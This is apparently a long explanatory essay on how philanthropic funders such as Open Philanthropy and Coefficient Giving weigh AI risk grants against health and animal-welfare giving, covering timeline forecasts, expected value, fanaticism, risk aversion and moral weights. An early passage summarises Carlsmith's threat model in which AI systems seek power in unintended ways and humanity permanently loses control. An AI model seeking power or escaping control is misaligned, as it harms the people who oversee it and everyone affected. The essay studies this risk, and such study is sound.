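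The 20-year forecast strongly influenced Open Philanthropy's priorities, and by early 2019 the organisation was deciding which causes should grow most as its giving increased. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, set out to give the forecast a stronger basis. She shared the result for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) and warned that it did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

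Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative system. Since nobody knew, she used several biological reference points, or anchors, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much computing, as hardware became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. She divided her probability among the anchors and, as Epoch AI explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

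Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky had given at least a 10% chance by 2036. AI Prophecy Index gives Cotra's date for a 50% chance as about 2052 in her original report and about 2040 in her 2022 update. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credited her with foreseeing that more computing power would drive the AI boom, but judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Most participants in the debate now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so if Karnofsky's 10% was wrong, it was probably too low.

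An early arrival date doesn't show that AI will be dangerous, however. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, examined this second premise in a 2021 report. He broke the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

1. People become able to build AI systems that can plan and that outperform humans at important tasks (65%).
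2. They have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause great damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

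The probability of the whole chain is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Because he multiplied estimates for separate steps, critics can see exactly where they disagree. Changing the third step from 40% to 4%, for example, lowers the original total to about 0.5%. But each figure is still one person's judgement, and multiplying them does not make them better supported.

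In 2023 Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to challenge its views through its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 in prizes. Essays addressed how likely it was that AI would match human abilities by 2043, or how likely a loss of control was to end in catastrophe if such AI arrived by 2070. Both top prizes went to essays that argued against Open Philanthropy's position. The economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be very rich or dead soon have less reason to save, which should push up long-term rates, and rates were low. Quintin Pope disputed an analogy with human evolution that some researchers had used to predict a sudden loss of control. The judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays.

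Coefficient Giving has since become more confident that the technology is close. In September 2026, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. The writer had also come to expect it sooner, because of rapid progress in AI abilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, AI companies' unprecedented revenue growth and daily experience of using the technology. One team now plans specifically for it to arrive within a few years. The writer remains uncertain, but thinks most of the grants would be worth making even if it takes much longer.

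### The cost of saving a life in expectation

None of these forecasts gives the value of a grant. For that, a funder also needs to know how far the grant would reduce the danger. An illustrative sum shows how small the reduction can be, even if it counts only people alive today and leaves out future generations. Suppose a funder spends $100 million and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion of them by 1 in 100,000. The expected number of lives saved is

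8,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80,000,

and each costs $100 million ÷ 80,000 = $1,250. This is a quarter of Berger's figure of about $5,000 for well-studied health programmes.

The same $100 million would save 20,000 people through health programmes. To match that, the AI grants would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 20,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 2.5 in a million. The comparison slightly favours AI, because these health programmes mostly save young children, who have more years left to live than the average person.

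A funder can look up the world's population, and trials support the $5,000 figure, but no data support the 1 in 100,000. Since nobody can run a trial on such grants, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends, among other methods, estimating intermediate outputs. For example, a funder could count the researchers a grant had trained, but would still have to guess how much each one reduced the risk.

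The guess is easier to judge as a share of the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, $100 million in grants would have to cut that risk by one part in 4,000 to match health programmes, and if the chance is 0.1%, by one part in 400. Both shares are averages, so they already allow for grants that fail or do harm.

The answer also depends on when the money is spent. In 2016, $100 million would have paid for the entire field for about 15 years at that year's rate of spending, so it might have removed a noticeable share of the danger. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and the next $100 million will probably go to less promising projects than the first did. But a catastrophe that seemed distant in 2016 may now be only a few years away, which could make each useful project more valuable. Nobody has measured either effect, and many people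 are reluctant to base a $100 million decision on a probability this small and uncertain.

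## Where expected value is a poor guide to long shots

A donor might hesitate over such a grant for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different reply: the estimate behind it could be wrong, the chance of success seems too small to act on, or the grant could make matters worse.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose three charities all achieve nothing. An analyst estimates the value of each, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low and have a standard deviation of one unit. If the analyst picks the charity with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, although the charity is worth zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives this example, and a Forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, reproduces it. Picking the highest estimate favours overestimated charities as well as good ones, so the chosen charity will tend to achieve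 less than estimated even if the analyst has no bias.

The problem is worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 programmes, half of them well studied and half speculative. The two groups had the same average effect, and their true effects had the same spread of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a spread of 50 lives for the well-studied programmes and 200 for the speculative ones. A donor who picked the programme with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

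Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what the analyst would have expected before studying the programme. The weight that the new estimate deserves is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²).

In the simulation, the weight given to the estimate, w, is 0.8 for the well-studied programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. If the analyst's starting expectation is zero, an estimate of 250 lives falls to 200 for a well-studied programme and to 50 for a speculative one.

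A hits-based funder can reasonably reply that the weight depends on the ratio of the two spreads, and Karnofsky's argument for hits-based giving assumes that ambitious grants differ enormously in what they achieve. If the true effects of the speculative programmes had a spread of 400 lives, w would be 0.8 for them too, and they would need no extra discount. But the funder would then have to know that differences in the estimates reflect differences in the true effects, and, as titotal points out, nobody observes the true effects, even in global health. GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the curse, though it multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13, largely because they rest on follow-ups to a single experiment. AI risk grants have no comparable experiment whose results a funder could discount.

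### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky had made a similar argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He asked readers to choose between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. The website BeerAdvocate built this intuition into its ratings by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Under the same formula, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 ≈ 3.97, and the older one about 4.70.

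Karnofsky applied this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough for the expected harm to justify paying. Karnofsky assumed that the values of ordinary actions follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of 1. If someone estimates the value of paying at X, with an error whose spread is also X, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100, so a more extravagant claim counts for less.

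The philosopher Toby Ord, of the charity adviser Giving What We Can, replied in the comments. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates, but he saw this as a way to calculate expected value correctly, not a reason to stop maximising it. He also denied that a bell curve, or its logarithmic version, fits the mugger's case. The shape of the distribution matters for hits-based giving, which assumes that extreme successes are much more common than a bell curve would imply. If they are, a very large estimate can keep more of its value after the adjustment.

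In 2011 Karnofsky generally preferred strong evidence that a donation would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more. Five years later he defended grants that were more than 90% likely to fail. Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) helps explain how he could hold both positions. A sequence thinker builds one model, puts a best guess on each step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several angles and limits how much any uncertain one can count, however large the number it produces.

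Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker might cut the estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, to allow for various doubts. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but the space charity still comes out ahead if a space-faring future would contain enough people. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, then weighs it against expert opinion, the quality of the two organisations and the record of similar charities.

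Karnofsky trusted cluster thinking with final decisions mainly because one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation. He also thought that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let an outlier dominate. A drawback of cluster thinking is that nobody else can easily check how much weight each perspective was given. Using it also means counting conventional opinion against unusual ideas, which are what hits-based funders look for. Karnofsky therefore used sequence thinking to find and explore ideas, and cluster thinking to choose between them. He let an argument gain weight as people investigated it, as with the case for worrying about global catastrophic risks, which he had first dismissed as a naive chain of logic.

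This is a reasonable way to protect a decision from one bad number, but it does not remove the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities informally is still uncertain, possibly biased and looking for the best option. The charity that seems most promising may be the one the donor has misjudged most. When a model's predictions fail, forecasters can learn that they gave it too much weight, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe rarely gets such feedback.

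### Tiny chances of vast benefits

The second worry remains even when the estimates are accurate. Suppose a donor knows that a grant has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. If success would be good enough, the grant has a higher expected value than any ordinary charity, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is large enough that having that probability of it is better than the guarantee. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future, and expected value theory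 favours it even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Most people find this absurd, but rejecting it also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone who is about to die and holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹.

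Beckstead and Thomas call someone who takes every trade reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. Someone who stops is timid, because at some point they turn down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid a slight drop in its probability. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Few people want to deny that, so most must choose between recklessness and timidity.

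Timidity has strange results, even though it sounds like common sense. The most natural way to justify it is to put a ceiling on how much value the world can contain. If distant galaxies were already full of happy people, the world might be close to the ceiling, and then lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show that other forms of timidity also make a choice depend on what happens in remote places that it can't affect. A donor could instead ignore any probability below some threshold, but would then have to explain how to choose when every possible outcome is that unlikely.

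Recklessness is also a problem, because a reckless person will give up any finite benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite one. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism anyway, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This is a reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. Philosophers still disagree about fanaticism. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy the intuition in full generality without giving up other plausible principles, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends one of his own arguments from objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and others.

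### Whether AI risk is such a case

Open Philanthropy did not think its AI work was a case of Pascal's mugging. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, listed five kinds of uncertainty, from the toss of a fair coin to the mugger's threat. The estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years was in the middle. He considered expected value the accepted answer for the coin, but worried that simply asking oneself for a probability fails for AI as well as for the mugger.

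A 10% chance of transformative AI is not tiny, and neither is Carlsmith's later estimate of a more than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. But a donor also needs to estimate the probability that a grant will change the outcome. Buchak, in *Should Effective Altruism Focus on Global Health or Existential Threats?*, treats the chance of a threat and the chance of having an impact on it as separate unknowns, both hard to estimate. If a town has a 10% chance of flooding this year, one more sandbag might still have only a one-in-a-million chance of keeping the water out.

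Health programmes that save a life for every $5,000 they spend would save 200 lives with $1 million. Counting only people alive today, an AI grant of the same size would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 40 million. A grant can therefore have only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is quite likely.

The best reply is to judge the grants together. Suppose 1,000 such grants, costing $1 billion in all, would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each grant would lower it by an average of 1 in 100,000, which is 400 times the reduction needed to match the health programmes. A donor who refused every grant because its share was too small would give up the whole percentage point. Petra Kosonen argues more generally, in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that ignoring very small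 probabilities does not defeat the case for focusing on the far future. Someone can still reject the grants because they doubt that $1 billion would lower the risk by a whole percentage point, but no theory of tiny probabilities will settle how much the money would achieve.

Counting future generations brings back the problem of fanaticism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill assume that at least a quadrillion people are still to come, in expectation. A $1 million grant then matches the health programmes if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 5 trillion, so a donor can have severe doubts about the grant and still find that it has the higher expected value. Karnofsky had rejected a very similar argument from MIRI's supporters. A funder can avoid relying on this argument by checking whether the grant would still be worthwhile if only people alive today counted.

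### Grants that make matters worse

Some grants do harm, and high stakes multiply the harm as well as the benefit.

A grant might have a 25% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a 15% chance of raising it by the same amount, and otherwise no effect. In expectation, it lowers the risk by (0.25 − 0.15) ÷ 100,000, or 1 in a million, which saves 8,000 of the people alive today. If the true chance of harm is 30%, the same grant causes 4,000 more deaths in expectation. Smith and Winkler's correction would not fix this mistake if the analyst's starting expectation was zero, because it would shrink the estimate towards zero without changing its sign.

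People can disagree about whether the expected value of an AI risk grant is positive or negative, as they do about Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Muehlhauser borrows the philosopher Hilary Greaves's idea of complex cluelessness, in which a person has specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no accepted way to weigh them. Multiplying by a larger number of future people doesn't settle the question, because it increases the possible good and the possible harm equally.

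Doing nothing leaves the original danger in place and may be the riskier choice. A funder can instead treat some kinds of grant more cautiously than others. Coefficient Giving notes that a badly run advocacy campaign might set back the policy it was meant to promote, and aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable. GiveWell's 2014 post adds that the worse the immediate harm, the stronger the evidence a funder should need for the distant benefit. Karnofsky expected ordinary moral rules to help most where nobody has thought of the important consequences. These rules exclude some reckless plans, but they are less useful for a well-meant grant whose side effects are unclear.

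### Risk aversion and human extinction

Expected value theory gives a bad outcome exactly the weight its probability warrants. Some philosophers think a person may reasonably give it more. The best-developed theory of this kind is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts from the worse one and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p) in place of its probability p:

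value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

For a risk-averse person, r(p) is smaller than p. A simple choice is r(p) = p².

Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* shows that attitudes to risk and ambiguity affect whether a donor should prefer a small, certain good to a large, unlikely one. They can also justify dividing money between charities. But whether risk aversion counts against long shots depends on what the donor is averse to.

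Suppose the donor wants to avoid a terrible future, survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, and the chance of extinction is 10%. Cutting that chance to 9% raises expected value by 0.01. If the donor weights probabilities by r(p) = p², it raises the risk-weighted value by 0.91² − 0.90² = 0.0181, nearly twice as much. Risk aversion makes preventing extinction more attractive to this donor, just as it makes insurance more attractive.

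Now suppose the donor wants to avoid wasting the money, and so cares about the difference the grant makes. The grant has a 1% chance of making any difference, so success gets a weight of 0.01² = 0.0001, a hundredth of its probability. The same attitude to risk therefore counts heavily against the grant.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022) that a risk-averse person who cares about the far future may have reason to hasten extinction. His argument includes the possibility of a long future full of misery, which would be worse than extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 70% chance of leading to a good future worth 1 and a 30% chance of leading to a terrible one worth −1. The expected value of survival is 0.4, so survival is better than extinction. But its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02, which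 makes extinction slightly better. The result depends on how likely and how bad the terrible future is. If the chances are 80% and 20%, the risk-weighted value of survival is 0.28, so survival is better.

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How Can Risk Aversion Affect Your Cause Prioritization?*, compared causes under several attitudes to risk, including aversion to the worst outcomes, to making no difference and to unclear probabilities. Campaigns to get companies to stop using eggs from caged hens did well under nearly all of them, while how well work on existential risk did depended much more on the attitude chosen. Knowing that a funder is risk-averse is therefore not enough to determine whether it should spend more or less on AI risk.

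Buchak's theory doesn't rule out fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the weight r(p) is above zero for every probability above zero, so a large enough prize, however unlikely, still outweighs a certain benefit unless there is a limit on how valuable a prize can be.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects any risk aversion in giving. He thinks people can be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. His argument is most persuasive against a donor's fear of wasting money, since the people who might be helped have no stake in whether that particular donor succeeds.

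The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people may ignore tiny probabilities because they live only once and make too few choices for their luck to even out. Wilkinson replies that countless people's choices shape the world, so some very long shots will succeed if enough people take them. This reply works well for independent bets. If 1,000 donors each fund a different medical project with a 1% chance of success, about ten projects should succeed. AI risk grants are less independent because they all bear on the same few dangers, and extinction can happen only once.

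## What a worldview is and why worldviews resist comparison

Every expected value calculation needs a unit. Lives saved is a workable unit for comparing AI grants with health programmes, but it leaves out farm animals and is hard to apply to people who may never be born. A funder who wants to include them has to decide how much they count, and thoughtful people disagree about that even when they share the same evidence.

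### Facts, values and method

Open Philanthropy defines a worldview as a set of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate) beliefs" that favour a particular kind of giving. One might favour helping the global poor through proven charities, another helping farm animals, and a third preventing global catastrophes.

Some of the uncertainty about which worldview to follow is empirical, such as how many hens a campaign frees from cages or how likely AI is to cause a disaster. Some is normative, or moral. Someone who knew every fact about a hen's life might still not know how much its suffering matters compared with a child's. The rest is methodological, about how to reason with little evidence, as in Karnofsky's contrast between sequence and cluster thinking.

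Philosophers usually separate facts from values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reserves the term "moral uncertainty" for doubt about fundamental principles. Open Philanthropy groups all three kinds of doubt together because they are often hard to disentangle in practice. For example, a donor might believe that the far future matters most but support malaria nets because nobody can predict how a gift will affect the year 3000. Another might support the same nets for a very different reason, believing that we have a special duty to people alive today.

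### The lists of 2018 and 2025

In a 2018 paper for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky built a list of worldviews by varying which creatures matter morally and how far into the future to consider.

On what Karnofsky called the animal-inclusive view, most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could cheaply help have at least 1% as much moral weight as a person, while on the human-centric view they have none. He admitted this division was crude, but he thought most people held one view or the other.

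A longtermist judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future. In Karnofsky's account, this usually requires believing that bringing a happy person into existence matters at least 1% as much as raising an existing person from low wellbeing to high, and that speculation about the distant future is a good enough basis for giving. A near-termist might count only the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or might include future generations but cap their number at 10 to 100 times today's population.

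Karnofsky's intuitions favoured people who will exist whatever a funder does. But he thought there was a chance of well over 10% that he would eventually change his mind and consider preventing extinction at least a trillion times more valuable than if he counted only present lives.

The two choices allow four combinations, but Karnofsky saw little practical difference between the two longtermist ones. A funder could use the odds of civilisation reaching a good and secure future as the measure whether or not animals count. That left three main worldviews: longtermist, near-termist human-centric and near-termist animal-inclusive.

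The list has since changed. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the page that replaced the original 2016 essay, names four:

- Global health and wellbeing, which generally favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk, the outlook behind the AI and biosecurity grants.
- Scientific and technological progress, which favours improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
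- The animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern to other animals.

These four no longer come from two moral questions. "Catastrophic risk" has replaced the "longtermist" label, and such risks also threaten people alive now. Science had no worldview of its own in 2018, when Karnofsky wanted a research budget largely for practical reasons, such as keeping good scientific advisers. The health and science worldviews differ mainly on how progress happens, so a person could easily accept both. Worldviews are hardest to compare when they disagree on a moral question such as whether hens count, where nobody can consistently hold both views.

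### What a hen's year is worth

Open Philanthropy used hens as its main example in 2016. It estimated that campaigns to stop companies using eggs from caged hens spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar spent. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of

200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years,

or one hen-year per cent. GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation was about $100 for each year of human life. If a hen's year matters as much as a human's, the campaigns therefore do $100 ÷ $0.01 = 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If hens don't count, the campaigns do no good at all.

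Even if we value people more highly than hens, one charity is still likely to be much better than the other. The campaigns are 1,000 times better if a human year is worth ten hen-years, and 100 times better if it is worth a hundred. The two charities are equally good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true ratio was close to that.

The number of hens is also uncertain. In *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*, Bollard (2016) estimated for Open Philanthropy that a dollar spared about 250 hens a year in a cage, assuming the campaigns brought companies' pledges forward by five years. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* gives a lower range. If each of those 9 to 120 years is also 25% better, the campaigns do between 225 and 3,000 times as much good as the nets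 when hens and humans count equally. Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy has since estimated that the gap between animal and human work is within one order of magnitude rather than three.

A funder would not learn how much a hen matters morally from better data on cages. Open Philanthropy's long report on which creatures deserve moral concern gives rough probabilities that various species are conscious in a way its author cared about, but he was not comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses at their relative moral weights.

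### Averaging in humans and averaging in chickens

The obvious way to deal with this doubt is to average over it. In the 2018 paper, Open Philanthropy supposes that there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. The expected weight of a chicken is then

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%.

At that weight, helping 1,000 people is better than helping 100,000 chickens but worse than helping 300,000. The cage-free campaigns do 50 times as much good as the bed nets. Even if the chance that chickens count is only 10%, the campaigns are ten times better, so a funder who averages this way would put most of its near-term money into animals while thinking they probably don't matter.

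The calculation treats the value of a human as fixed. A funder could just as well fix the value of a chicken and ask how many chickens a human is worth. The answer is 100 on the animal-inclusive view and infinite on the human-centric view, where a chicken's value is zero. To keep the numbers finite, suppose that a chicken counts for a billionth of a human on the human-centric view, which is practically zero. A human is then worth either 100 chickens or a billion, and the average is about 500 million. On this calculation, the bed nets do about 50,000 times as much good as the campaigns, although the funder's beliefs and the odds have barely changed.

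The arithmetic is correct both times. The average of 1/100 and roughly zero is 1/200, but the average of 100 and a billion is about 500 million, not 200. Averaging a ratio favours whichever side could have the larger advantage in the chosen unit.

A well-known puzzle in decision theory has the same structure. As *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* explains, someone picks one of two envelopes, knowing only that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much as the chosen one, so its expected value seems to be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25 times the chosen envelope's value. Swapping therefore seems best, but the same reasoning would then favour swapping back.

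If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, swapping either gains or loses $10, so on average it gains nothing. The mistake is to treat "the amount in my envelope" as a fixed unit, when it is $10 if swapping gains money and $20 if swapping loses money.

Donors can make the same mistake. *Multiplier Arguments Are Often Flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two identical charities, each with an independent 50% chance of doing 1 unit of good per dollar and a 50% chance of doing 1,000. A donor who averages the ratios would conclude that the second charity does 250.5 times as much good as the first, even though the average difference between them is zero.

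The puzzle of the envelopes has a solution because a dollar is worth the same in either envelope. It is less clear whether moral value has a similar common unit. Brian Tomasik discusses this in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, on the website Reducing Suffering. He imagines a choice between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from the same pain, and assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human if every individual counts equally, but half as good if individuals count in proportion to their neuron counts.

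Tomasik thinks averaging works if the doubt is factual. Suppose a donor has decided to measure pleasure by a certain kind of brain activity, knows that a human scores 1, and thinks two elephants are equally likely to score 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so the donor should favour them.

Moral doubt is different because the donor is choosing between two scales. Multiplying every value in a moral theory by 1,000 changes none of its recommendations, just as converting a price list into another currency leaves the same items cheapest. But if Tomasik multiplies only the values in the theory that ranks the human higher, the human's average rises to 500.5 and the elephants' to 251, so the human now has the higher average. Because he sees no correct multiplier, he doesn't think there is a correct average.

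### The case for a human unit

Some philosophers think this conclusion is too strong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, compare two forms of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count. In their example, a world of 100 humans is worth 100 units on both theories. Adding 800 animals raises the total to 500 on the theory that counts animals, which values each at half a human, and leaves it at 100 on the other. Someone who came to care about animals would naturally conclude that the world contained more value than they had thought, and would have no reason to value humans less.

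The alternative is to give both theories the same range, so that the best world is worth 100 on each. The 100 humans are then worth only 20 on the theory that includes animals, although nothing in that theory justifies lowering their value. Karnofsky also found the human unit more intuitive, because more seems to be at stake in the world if animals count.

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* adds a reason for choosing humans in particular. It defends a Rethink Priorities project that estimated how much pleasure and pain various farmed species can feel compared with people. We already know from experience how bad a migraine feels, so learning the true ratio between human and chicken suffering would change only our estimate of how much chickens can suffer. If this is right, a funder should hold the human value fixed and average over the possible values for chickens.

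One reader of *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* asked about a sentient alien, who could object to our choice of unit. Like us, the alien would know its own pain directly, so it could base its unit on that pain. The alien and a human might then each decide to help the other's species.

A more practical difficulty is that the argument from experience assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. *Multiplier Arguments Are Often Flawed* gives an example in which human lives are worth much more if hedonism is false:

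| | Global health, good per dollar | Animal welfare, good per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism is true (50%) | 1 | 500 |
| Hedonism is false (50%) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average | 500.5 | 250.5 |

The writer supports life-saving charities mainly because people want to live, which doesn't matter in itself under hedonism. A commenter on *Multiplier Arguments Are Often Flawed* replied that animals may also have desires that matter. If so, the 1 in the right-hand column would be higher.

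The hen example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a human life is worth k times as much if the human-centric view is true as it is if the animal-inclusive view is true. With even odds between the views, and a chicken worth either 1% of a human or nothing, the campaigns do

100 ÷ (1 + k)

times as much good as the bed nets. The natural human unit makes k equal to 1, and the campaigns win by 50 to 1. If k is 99 the two are level, and if k is 999 the bed nets are ten times better. No study of hens could reveal the value of k.

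### The case for incommensurability

Setting k at 1 is reasonable for two theories as similar as those in *Moral Uncertainty*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common-ground approach and notes that its scope seems limited. The approach may work for theories that add up overlapping kinds of value, but it provides no way to compare a utilitarian's total with a Kantian's duty not to lie.

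Coefficient Giving argues that its worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning they have no obvious shared scale. It rejects using the value of saving a human life today as a common unit. In its view, someone who prizes social bonds and reciprocity among living people and someone who adds up welfare across species or over millions of years disagree about what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. It acknowledges that this position is controversial and does not claim that it is obviously correct.

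MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show why even a small change of mind can make it unclear how the values in someone's old and new views compare. Their character Thomas believes that human welfare is worth ten times as much as animal welfare, because humans are rational. He then decides that the two are equally valuable. He may now think that rationality adds nothing, so humans matter less than he had believed, or that animals are rational too, so they matter more. The ratio is the same either way. The three philosophers suggest treating these as two theories and dividing one's confidence between them. This makes a calculation possible, but a funder would have to choose the weights by judgement, and that choice could determine the result.

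Karnofsky's other objection to averaging has less to do with moral theory. Some people leave animals out because they distrust explicit guesses at moral weights and prefer a conventional view when they know so little. Averaging relies on such guesses, so anyone who uses it has already assumed that these people are wrong. He called worldviews "practically incommensurable" when nobody has a fair and workable way to put them on a common scale. The same problem arises with the long-term future. A near-termist may distrust speculation because its record seems poor, but the calculation meant to weigh this doubt depends mostly on speculation.

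Still, distrust of a calculation doesn't show that the right weight for a chicken is zero, which is also a guess. Karnofsky did not exempt every reason for ignoring animals from ordinary averaging. He saw no evidence that could justify high confidence that animals lack consciousness, and thought averaging was the right way to handle doubt on that point. This agrees with Tomasik's distinction. A donor who leaves out hens only because they may feel nothing has a factual doubt, and even a small chance that they feel pain should count.

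Using a natural unit can also let one worldview determine almost every decision. *Moral Uncertainty* compares total utilitarianism, which counts everyone who will ever live, with a version that counts only people who already exist. Both give present people the same value, so the obvious unit is the value of a present person. About 7 billion people were alive, and the expected future population was at least tens of trillions. Even if that figure were only 10 trillion, a funder who was 99% sure that future people don't count would still give them the combined weight of 100 billion present people, about 14 times the weight of everyone alive.

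Some philosophers take such results as evidence that the theories can't be compared. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that a few implausible cases don't show that comparison is impossible in general, and that the fault may instead lie in maximising an average across theories. Karnofsky was unsure how far incommensurability extends and expected to compromise by giving more money, but not nearly all of it, to worldviews with more at stake. Coefficient Giving accepts that dividing money among worldviews according to their credibility will not produce the best result by any single standard.

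## The arguments for splitting money across worldviews

A funder could choose one standard for judging grants and keep to it, even if no single standard can settle how good a grant is. Karnofsky gives the case for doing this in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) before he argues for a split. He thinks a funder with perfect information and perfect insight into its own values would probably find some worldviews much better guides to giving than others. Suppose the grants that one worldview favours do 10,000 times as much good as any others if it is right, and no good if it is wrong. If it has a 1% chance of being right, those grants do 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 times as much good as the others in expectation.

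Investors spread their money because going bankrupt would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. A funder that backs the wrong worldview may accomplish very little, but it suffers no extra penalty like bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral in this sense, so it needed a reason other than fear of failure to split its money across worldviews.

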